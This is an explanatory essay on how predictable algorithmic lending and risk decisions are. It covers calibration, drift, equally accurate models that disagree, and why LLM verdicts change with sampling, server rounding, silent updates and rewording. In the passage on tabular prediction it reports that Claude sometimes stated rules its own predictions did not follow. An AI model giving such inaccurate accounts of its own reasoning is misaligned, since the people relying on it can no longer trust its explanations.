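*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that, for generative models, it makes more sense to forecast performance or safety than the full output. A lender needs to know in advance how often generated refusal letters will misstate the reason, not how each letter will be worded.

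### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among borrowers to whom it gives an 89% chance of repaying, about 89% should repay. A common measure sorts N cases into groups with similar predictions and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (cases in group / N) × |observed share − average predicted probability|

Suppose the lender makes 600 loans to applicants with 6 points and 400 to applicants with 7. The card predicts that 89% of the first group and 94% of the second will repay, but only 85% and 92% do. The calibration error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points.

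Other measures show what kind of error it is. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* uses several standard ones. Calibration-in-the-large tests whether predictions are too high or too low overall. The calibration slope comes from regressing outcomes on the model's log-odds, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It also reflects how well the model separates good risks from bad ones, which calibration alone does not. A lender whose borrowers repay 90% of the time could assign everyone a probability of 90% and be perfectly calibrated, but could not use that figure to choose between them.

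A model can also rank people well while its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a recession halves the odds of repayment at every score. The card ranks applicants in the same order, but the odds at 6 points fall from 8.2:1 to about 4.1:1, and the probability of repayment falls from 89% to 80%. If a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £500, the lender now loses money on applicants it still approves. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) identifies this as a risk for lenders that watch only a ranking measure.

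The lender also cannot check the 82% it gave the refused applicant unless it lends to some people with that score.

### When the population changes

A fixed model can become less reliable because the world changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of change, or drift. Feature drift is a change in the mix of cases, for example if the lender starts advertising to students and fewer applicants have spent two years in the same job. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the facts and the outcome, as in the recession example. Prediction drift is a change in the mix of outputs. A lender can observe prediction drift immediately, but it does not prove that the model has become less accurate.

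Banks often measure a change in mix with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum runs over the possible answers or score bands. If the share of applicants with a clean payment record falls from 80% to 70%, the PSI for that question is about 0.05. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) combined this index with other signals to monitor a model trained on LendingClub loans from 2008. By 2018 the cumulative drift score was 26.7, above the alarm level of 20. This was a deliberate stress test, since a lender would normally update its model during those years. The score measures accumulated change rather than loss of accuracy.

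Measuring the loss itself requires outcomes, which may take years to arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a statistical test that raises an alarm when a model's average loss since deployment rises too far above its benchmark. This average can rise slowly when the model gets worse, because one bad month after two good years makes up only a twenty-fifth of it.

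Error rates can change substantially even when the decision rule stays fixed. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built scorecards to predict whether people released from prisons in Catalonia would return within five years. Among people who did not return, the scorecards wrongly flagged 26% in the training data but 43% of those released in 2019. The training data may explain part of this increase, because for releases from 2015 to 2018 it included only people who had reoffended.

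### Equally good models that disagree

Retraining can reverse a decision even when the population has not changed. Suppose the lender refits its scorecard on a slightly different sample of loans, and the new card is just as accurate. The new card gives 4 points instead of 3 for a steady job, and 3 instead of 4 for a clean payment record. The refused applicant now scores 6 and gets the loan, although their file is the same.

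This is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that decide the same person's case differently. To study it, researchers start with a reference model h₀ and collect every model of the same type whose error is at most a small amount ε higher. This collection is the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = {h : error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε}

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name in 2001, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Marx and colleagues use two measures of disagreement within the set. Below, 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree:

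ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one model in the set would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the organisation switched to one other model.

Their example has 100 people and two yes/no facts, with 25 people for each combination of answers. The outcome is positive when exactly one fact is "yes". A linear model can get at most 75 people right, and four different linear models do so, each misjudging a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Everyone's decision depends on which model the organisation picks, so ambiguity is 100%.

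Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, which limits discrepancy to twice the reference model's error plus ε. Accurate models therefore leave less room for disagreement, but predictions about reoffending leave a lot. With a tolerance of one percentage point, Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 4% to 53% across their eight datasets. On the COMPAS data for any rearrest, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

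These are worst-case figures, since one model with a different prediction is enough to count a person as ambiguous. But a casual check can miss most of the problem. Fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings to the same data showed ambiguity of only 10%. Ambiguity can also differ by race. For violent rearrest, it was 73% for African Americans and 37% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found a different pattern for models that output a probability of rearrest, with ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 39% for African Americans and 49% for white people. Its results also depended on whether the models matched in loss, ranking or calibration.

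### How arbitrary decisions are in practice

Self-consistency measures how often typical models disagree, rather than whether any model does. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (ensembles of randomised trees) on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. For about half the people, two randomly chosen models agreed less than 70% of the time, so at most about 82% of the models gave the same answer. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split almost evenly. On another common dataset, about people's incomes, self-consistency was above 90% for most cases.

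Predictability depends heavily on the amount of training data. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) simulated 1,000 regressions, each trained on a different sample of 100 patients. One person with a true risk of about 50% received estimates from 14% to 85%. The paper then used real records of heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days. With 40,830 patients, retraining changed a person's estimated risk by an average of 0.3 percentage points. With 300 patients, the average change was 3 points, and estimates for someone with an estimated risk of 50% ranged from about 10% to 80%. The paper recommends reporting, for each person, the share of retrained models that would put them on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model.

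Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia. They compared 78 scorecards with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two cards picked at random classified 91% of people released in 2019 the same way, although their points differed considerably. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. All the cards had to lower the risk score when a prisoner made progress in rehabilitation, which may have limited the disagreement.

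The 91% cannot be compared directly with the 44% ambiguity on the COMPAS data, because the two figures measure different things. The figure to compare with ambiguity is the roughly 30% of people for whom the 78 cards did not all give the same prediction. That figure is probably too low, because the search did not find every card in the Rashomon set.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that models that agree on a decision may reach it on different grounds. A retrained scorecard could refuse the same applicant but produce a different notice of reasons.

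One remedy is to send unstable cases to a person. Cooper and colleagues let an ensemble abstain when self-consistency fell below 75%. On the income data, its error rate was 8% on the cases it decided and would have been close to 40% on the rest. On the COMPAS data, almost half the cases would have gone to a person, which few courts could manage.

Another remedy is to give each person the lowest risk score from any of the cards. When Singh and Castillo did this for prisoners, accuracy on the 2019 releases was 71%, compared with 65% for ordinary scorecards trained without the limit on group differences. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 28%, but the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17% to 31%. A lender could likewise approve anyone whom at least one of its equally good cards would approve, but it would have to pay for the extra defaults.

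Human judgement may also offset some of the arbitrariness. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly showed admissions officers at a selective US university a score from one of two similarly accurate models. The models put 73% of the 19,545 applications in different tenths of the ranking. Applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the more favourable score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point, which would matter to an applicant because only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers also read the whole file and had no score threshold to apply. Human judgement can't offset the arbitrariness when a lender automatically refuses everyone below 6 points.

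### Gaming a known rule

The objection that people will game a readable model applies to any predictable rule. The refused applicant could borrow a month's income from a relative, show the lender the balance and return the money the next day. The score would rise to 6 and the card's estimate to 89%, but the true chance of repayment would stay near 82%. If many applicants did this, the card would lose its calibration even though its arithmetic hadn't changed.

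Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure how much openness hurts the designer by dividing its losses under an open rule, which people can game, by its losses under a hidden one. That comparison favours secrecy if people do not try to game a rule they cannot see. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, reply that applicants do try, by learning what they can about the rule, so the designer has to guess what they believe about it. The paper defines a "price of opacity", the extra prediction error that secrecy causes when the designer has already allowed for gaming, and gives conditions under which openness is the better policy. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for some rules that include random choices. Its explanation is that the designer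 and the applicants share some interests, so a designer who hides the rule loses influence over how applicants respond.

These theoretical results do not show that every lender should publish its card, but they do suggest choosing facts that are hard to fake, such as the average balance over six months instead of the balance on one day. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) took this approach in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app modelled on those that base credit scores on phone use. It estimated how hard each kind of behaviour was to manipulate and built decision rules that allowed for that difficulty.

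Making decisions less repeatable is a poor defence. A fixed scorecard that rejects an application will reject the same application every time. If a system instead approves it in 10% of independent runs, someone who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one approval, unless the lender tracks earlier attempts.

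## Why a language model's decision on the same case can change

If a lender sends the invented applicant's file to an LLM twice, it may get a refusal the first time and an approval the second. The software may have drawn different tokens at random, the hardware may have rounded its sums differently, or the vendor may have replaced the model in between. Even a system that always gives the same output for identical input can change its decision when someone reorders the options or rewords the applicant's letter.

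### Random sampling

Before the softmax function turns token scores into probabilities, the software usually divides the scores by a number called the temperature, T:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the software picks the highest-scoring token more often. At a temperature of zero, it always picks that token.

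Suppose the score for "refuse" is 1.5 higher than the score for "approve", and no other token has a realistic chance. The probability of refusal is then 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5/T)), where T is the sampling temperature.

| Temperature | Chance of refusal | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 44% |
| 1 | 82% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The table applies to an LLM that gives its verdict straight away. If it writes out its reasoning first, the random draws that shape the reasoning can also affect the verdict.

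In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 50% at 1.0. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98% and 94% at the same temperatures. The smaller model's overall accuracy barely changed between runs, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed how often its individual answers changed.

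A language model that samples its output can still repeat it exactly. The random draws come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a run with the same seed, model, prompt and sampling settings will produce the same output if the arithmetic is also the same.

Customers cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Braintrust, which sells tools for building LLM applications, advises customers to set a temperature for GPT-5.1 and later models only when reasoning is off.

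### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

Even at temperature zero, when the software draws nothing at random, rounding can change the answer. Computers store the numbers inside an LLM with only a few significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

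An LLM's token scores come from very long sums. LLMs run on chips with many cores working in parallel, and servers process many users' requests together in a batch. A large batch provides enough work for each core to calculate whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software often splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and combines the results, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so their requests can slightly change the applicant's scores, even though the model never mixes the content of their requests with the applicant's file.

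This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got an identical result every time. This counts against the view many engineers had held, that outputs vary because parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would repeat all its outputs, but an individual customer has no way to arrange this.

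To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with downloadable weights. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and first differed in the sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses came out identical.

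The fix made the server slower. Thinking Machines Lab measured this on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55, and a version with one improved operation took 42.

### When rounding changes a decision

The 80 different texts about Feynman don't show how often a decision would change, because a model's wording can change while its answer stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero and varied only the load on the server. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%). Both models got about 94% of the problems right, so few were close calls. Decisions on borderline loan applications could well change more often.

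Rounding is more likely to change the output of an LLM that writes pages of reasoning than of one that returns a single word. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. The two texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then diverged rapidly.

Rounding also matters more when the leading options have similar probabilities. With two options, a small shift δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of one option by about p × (1 − p) × δ. A shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, one of 82% by 1.5 points, and one of 99% by only 0.1 points. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern when they ran small models 50 times on each prompt while varying the other requests in the batch. The token scores varied by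 similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities, but the probabilities themselves varied significantly only between about 10% and 90%. The results were similar across four models and four types of chip.

At temperature zero, rounding can change a token only if the top two scores are nearly tied. It would not directly change a verdict with a probability of 82%, but it could change a nearly tied token earlier in the reasoning, which could lead to a different verdict. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how easily rounding could change an answer. A lender could use this estimate to flag fragile decisions if its vendor provides the probabilities for the whole text.

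Answers seem to change more often on hard questions. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems five times each, requesting a temperature of zero. The answer to a given version of a problem changed 0.6 to 0.7 times on average over the five runs. Possible causes include rounding, the gateway used for the requests, which can send them to different providers, and models ignoring the temperature setting.

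### Servers that repeat exactly

vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running LLMs, now offer modes based on the Thinking Machines fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. This mode also accepts a seed for each request, so even randomly sampled answers can repeat.

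Besides batch size, the order of additions can change when a server processes a long prompt in chunks or reuses calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a server is deterministic if requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws always produce identical token scores, down to the last bit, whatever else the server is doing. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four special configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed every test. On Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches, although a mismatch in the last digits of a score would usually leave a decision unchanged. Qin and colleagues built a server with a computer-checked proof that it meets their definition, but it is slower than vLLM and SGLang in their ordinary modes.

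Other researchers have tried to reduce the overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text normally, then recompute the latest tokens in a fixed-size batch and go back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. Only requests that need repeatable output go through this check, so a bank could use it for credit decisions and skip it for drafting emails. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) describe systems that keep the batch size constant by padding empty places, which wastes computing power when few requests are running.

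Xin and colleagues fix in advance the settings that the software would otherwise choose according to the batch. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than the normal modes, whereas the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. If ordinary use gives similar results, speed will no longer be a strong reason to accept decisions that cannot be repeated.

All these guarantees apply only to one combination of model, hardware and settings. A lender that runs its own LLM can keep these constant, but one that uses a vendor's service has to rely on the vendor to do so. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed usually cannot remove numerical differences in such a service.

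### Model updates

A vendor can also replace the model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that vendors may do this without telling customers. According to the paper, OpenAI tells customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a code called a system fingerprint to help them track changes.

For an applicant, an update is like the refitted scorecard described earlier, which was just as accurate but reversed the refusal. The lender chooses when to refit its scorecard and can compare the old and new versions first, but it may not have that chance with a silent update. To watch for silent updates, it can regularly run a fixed set of old applications and check whether more decisions have changed than usually change between identical runs. A lender that uses a model with downloadable weights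 can avoid silent updates by keeping its copy of the file.

A decision may also change because the model received different information. An LLM that looks up the applicant's bank records may find a new transaction on the second run. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving everything the model received, including retrieved documents and lookup results, because otherwise nobody can repeat the original case.

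### Option order and rewording

Even the strictest of these servers guarantees the same result only for an identical prompt. If an employee changes "approve or refuse" to "refuse or approve", the LLM can consistently reach a different decision than it did with the original wording.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models about 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a policy for car accessories covers a damaged satnav. They asked each question in nine ways, for example with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or with options A and B swapped. Small changes could lead to very different conclusions. Some versions also contained a negation ("is John not covered?"), and the models' poor handling of negation was part of the problem. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old.

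Newer models seem steadier when a case is reworded. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made clinical decisions that raised ethical questions. Paraphrasing a case reversed less than 9% of decisions on average, compared with 3% for repeating the same text. The difference was not statistically significant, though paraphrasing may have had a modest effect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five families of leading models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate of disagreement could be close to zero or well above 10%.

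Typed classifiers, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, can also change their answers when a question is reworded or its options are reordered. *SecJev* (2026) tested four sizes of such a model on computer security questions. The models kept the same answer for 95.4% to 98.4% of paraphrased questions and for 97.4% to 98.8% of questions with reordered options. Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but on one task the accuracy of the model with 0.8 billion parameters fell from 39% to 32%.

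A language model's decision on the same case can change even when random sampling is turned off. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that answers still varied between paraphrases, and that models often answered one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly. In Akimitsu's experiment, adding an irrelevant passage to a problem reduced the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points. Answers remained as stable between runs as before, so a lender that tested only by repeating the same prompt would have missed the drop in accuracy.

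### Thirty-six versions of the same complaint

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on wording in financial decisions. The study used US consumers' complaints about financial companies. For each complaint, an AI system had to choose no action, a correction without payment, or a payment.

Two LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles. The styles combined two ages, three types of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of income and social status. The LLMs were instructed to keep every fact and change only how the complaint was written. Each LLM then chose remedies for its own rewrites, and Jev, a typed classifier, assessed both sets. The main test used 1,000 complaints, and Priest registered the main hypotheses before running it.

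When two versions of the same complaint differed only in style, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about payment in 3.8% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 6.3%. For comparison, Priest set Jev's threshold so that it awarded payment as often as the GPT models did, and Jev's decisions differed in 2.6% to 3.3% of pairs.

These percentages look small partly because payments were rare. GPT-4o-mini awarded one to 8.6% of all versions. Its decisions differed in 3.8% of pairs of versions, so the first version received a payment and the second did not in half that share, or 1.9%. A complainant who received a payment would therefore have had a 22% chance (1.9% divided by 8.6%) of losing it by writing in another of the styles. For GPT-5-mini, the chance was 28%. A complainant who was refused a payment would have had a much smaller chance of gaining one by rewriting, about 2% if GPT-4o-mini made the decision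 and 4% if GPT-5-mini did.

Average differences between groups were much smaller. Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-status style received slightly more generous remedies, but the share awarded a payment never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. Place had no detectable effect. The average differences can be small despite the reversals because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

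Several controls help to explain the reversals. Priest measured how much of Jev's probability shifted from some answers to others. The shift was 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice and 0.058 when the order of the options was reversed. It was 0.091 between two paraphrases in the same style and 0.092 between two in different styles, so the writer's supposed age or education added almost nothing to the effect of paraphrasing.

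The systems did respond to relevant facts. Priest had an LLM edit 200 complaints, either adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money or recasting the problem as the customer's mistake. Depending on the system, the gap in outcomes between the two edits was 49 to 387 times the largest average gap between styles. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of complaints awarded a payment differed by 91.5 percentage points.

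Because the rewrites may have changed the facts, two other LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, checked them without seeing the decisions. Claude flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 did so in 11.7%. They often flagged different rewrites, although each caught at least 98% of the edits that Priest had made deliberately. Among the audited complaints, removing every rewrite that either model had flagged reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. Altered facts therefore explain little of GPT-4o-mini's instability, but the estimate for Jev is too imprecise to rule out a larger role.

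Some of the reversals would have happened without any change in wording. When Priest later gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts again at a temperature of zero, 97.2% of its decisions matched the earlier ones. This showed no sign of a model update, but the other 2.8% changed for no visible reason. That 2.8% includes switches between no action and a correction without payment, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 3.8%.

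Priest also tried to reduce these gaps by having an LLM rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's average education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, measured on the three-step scale of remedies. The status gap in payments alone fell less, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. The system remained about as sensitive to relevant facts as before. But for Jev, the rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, so complaints originally written in younger and less educated styles did slightly better.

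Rewriting complaints in a standard style did not make individual decisions detectably steadier, probably because a standardised complaint is just another paraphrase. Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements about payment only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be due to chance. Averaging Jev's answers over all six orders of the options also made almost no difference. Standardising also removes signs of distress, which may show that a customer is vulnerable, so Priest recommends keeping the original text for human reviewers.

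The study cannot show which decisions were correct, and LLMs imitating groups of people may write differently from those people. The two GPT models are also much less capable than the best current models.

### Should a lender force the same answer every time?

Joshi and colleagues argue against making LLMs repeat their answers exactly by default. An LLM produces a range of possible answers, and fixing one of them hides how uncertain the model was. In their experiments, models that looked reliable with one fixed answer per prompt often failed when the researchers sampled several answers or reworded the prompt. Rare but dangerous answers appeared only after repeated sampling. The researchers propose instead that the mix of answers should stay the same from one day to the next, and that the meaning of an answer should survive small changes.

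The case for letting an LLM's output vary between runs is stronger for testing than for the final decision. If an LLM would approve an application in 51% of runs but a fixed seed produces a refusal, that refusal looks as firm as any other, and neither the lender nor the applicant learns how close it was. But a lender can run each application many times while testing the system, then use a fixed seed for the final decision. Anyone investigating a complaint could then reproduce that decision, and an applicant could not get approved by resubmitting the same form.

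Joshi and colleagues also point out that sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer can improve accuracy. The lender can make this procedure repeatable too, by saving the seeds. If each run has an 82% chance of refusing an applicant, the majority of five independent runs has a 96% chance of refusing. But voting does little to make the decision more consistent for an applicant whose chances are close to even. The lender can send such a case to a person instead, as it might when equally good scorecards disagree.

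### Are human officials more consistent?

A loan officer might also decide the same file differently on a different day, so an LLM's flip rate is more informative when compared with a human one. To measure the human rate, a researcher would have to give officials the same files twice, with enough time in between for them to forget their first decisions. None of the studies above did this.

Purushothama and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of 1,338 Americans who had judged the same kinds of insurance disputes in an earlier study. The correlation was moderate at best. However, the participants were members of the public, and the comparison shows whether LLMs agree with people, not whether a person would give the same answer twice.

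The university admissions experiment described earlier comes closer to measuring how often decisions reverse, because it tested whether an arbitrary difference in a score affected professional decisions. But its result, like Priest's gaps between groups, is an average, so it could hide many individual reversals. A bank could measure reversals directly by putting some old applications back into its loan officers' queue without telling them, and running the same files through its LLM.

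## Accuracy and calibration when a language model decides

A lender that replaces its scorecard with an LLM gives up the readable points, the exact answers to questions about a refusal and, in most cases, the guarantee that the same file always gets the same decision. On ordinary tables of facts, the LLM usually isn't better at telling good borrowers from bad ones, which might have justified these losses, because a regression or an ensemble of trees trained on enough past cases still predicts better. LLMs are more useful when the lender has few past cases, or when the important information is in free text.

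### Predicting reoffending in 2024

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, compared three LLMs with members of the public and the COMPAS risk tool, using the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo each predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, based on a short description of the person's age, sex, charge and criminal record. For the human predictions, the researchers used the majority vote of 20 online workers who had answered the same question about each defendant in an earlier study.

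None of the LLMs did better than the public or COMPAS. On average they came within two percentage points of COMPAS, although they had no known training for the task. COMPAS is not a demanding benchmark, since Rudin's list of three rules is about as accurate.

All three LLMs also predicted reoffending too often, most of all for Hispanic defendants. About 48% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, and the public and COMPAS both predicted reoffending at close to that rate. A regression's constant, like the −1.5 in the invented scorecard, makes its average prediction match past outcomes. An LLM given one defendant's description has no record of past outcomes to match. When the researchers added the COMPAS score to the prompt, the LLMs predicted reoffending less often and became more accurate.

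The researchers then attached photographs of people who were not the defendants. With these photos, GPT-4o and Llama generally predicted reoffending less often. A blank placeholder image had a similar effect, so the faces themselves seem to have mattered little. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer when given a photo, so the researchers added an instruction, in the photo experiments only, telling the models to act as a judge. Either the image or that instruction could therefore have changed the predictions, and neither contains information about the defendant.

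These models are now about two years old, and the researchers did not test any that reason at length before answering.

### Newer models on tables of facts

A more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, also did poorly on tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave it tables of past cases with their outcomes and asked it to classify new cases without running code. A score of 0 meant doing no better than always guessing the most common outcome, and 1 meant matching the best of eight classical methods. Claude averaged 0.42 across 11 small datasets.

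Having to combine many columns made Claude's predictions worse. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference, and Claude could find and copy an answer placed among 60 other columns. To vary the number of columns, the researchers replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them, which keep most of the information. The classical methods did as well or better with more columns, while Claude got worse. With 16 or more, Claude usually did no better than guessing the most common outcome. These mixtures have no meaning, so Claude could not use general knowledge about income or debt, as it could with a real credit file.

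Claude's predictions were also hard to explain. On tables with more than two columns, none of 252 versions of classical methods agreed with more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions, so fitting a simpler model would not have shown what Claude was doing. Claude sometimes stated rules that its predictions did not follow.

The study also gives a reason to distrust high scores on public data. In one test, the researchers removed every example of one outcome from the prompt, so a method that learned only from the prompt could never predict that outcome. On two well-known datasets, Claude still labelled the removed cases almost perfectly, which means it had memorised them. The LendingClub and COMPAS records are also public, so LLMs' results on them may be inflated.

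Results on credit data are similar. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Prahallad, 2026), an LLM given a few examples of credit card customers had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest. Adding the forest's predicted probability to the prompt raised the LLM's ROC-AUC to 0.78, so it still ranked customers no better than the forest alone. The LLM caught more of the customers who defaulted, but a lender can also catch more with a forest by lowering its threshold for predicting default. *PHBench* (2026) tested how well models could predict which start-ups would raise money from numbers alone, with names and descriptions removed. Tree ensembles substantially outperformed LLMs that had not been trained on the task.

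Fine-tuning, or training an existing LLM further on examples of the task, can close the gap. *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?*, a study of consumer loans in Chile by Beas Lagos and Díaz, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The best versions reached a ROC-AUC of nearly 0.80, close to that of LightGBM, the tree-ensemble method that beat three LLMs that had not been fine-tuned in the earlier SHAP study. A credit expert gave one model's explanations an average of 5.5 out of 7, but some of them left out relevant facts or did not fit the data. The models are old, but fine-tuning newer ones also requires past loans with known outcomes, and a lender that has those can train LightGBM for much less.

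### Typed classifiers

The company TypeSafe released Jev, a typed classifier, in mid-September 2026. Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity, Cloudflare and Amazon released similar products within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market*. Most adapt an existing small LLM, usually a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

A typed classifier takes text or data, along with questions whose possible answers are fixed. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the three types of question Jev accepts: a choice from up to 255 options, a score on a scale with 2 to 10 described levels, and a yes/no question. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text.

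A lender might send Jev an applicant's bank statements and ask whether they show a missed payment in the past year. Suppose Jev returns 0.93 for "yes". Ordinary program code then decides what happens next, for example by treating anything above 0.9 as a missed payment and anything below 0.1 as a clean record, and sending the rest to an employee. Nobody can read how Jev arrived at 0.93, but anyone at the lender can read and change the two thresholds.

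TypeSafe has not published how Jev works internally. Many open versions run the LLM once and keep only the next-token probabilities of the permitted answers. If "refuse" has a probability of 0.60, "approve" has 0.15 and all other tokens together have 0.25, the classifier divides the first two by their total of 0.75 and returns 0.80 for "refuse" and 0.20 for "approve".

Some developers also train the model to give better probabilities. Two open typed classifiers, Clef and Kev-27B, learned with proper scoring rules, according to Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest on average when the model states the true probability. The Brier score is one example. If an event happens with frequency q and the model states p, the average penalty is:

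q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

This is lowest when p = q, so exaggerating can't reduce it. But the training covers only a limited set of questions, and a lender's customers may be quite different from the cases in them.

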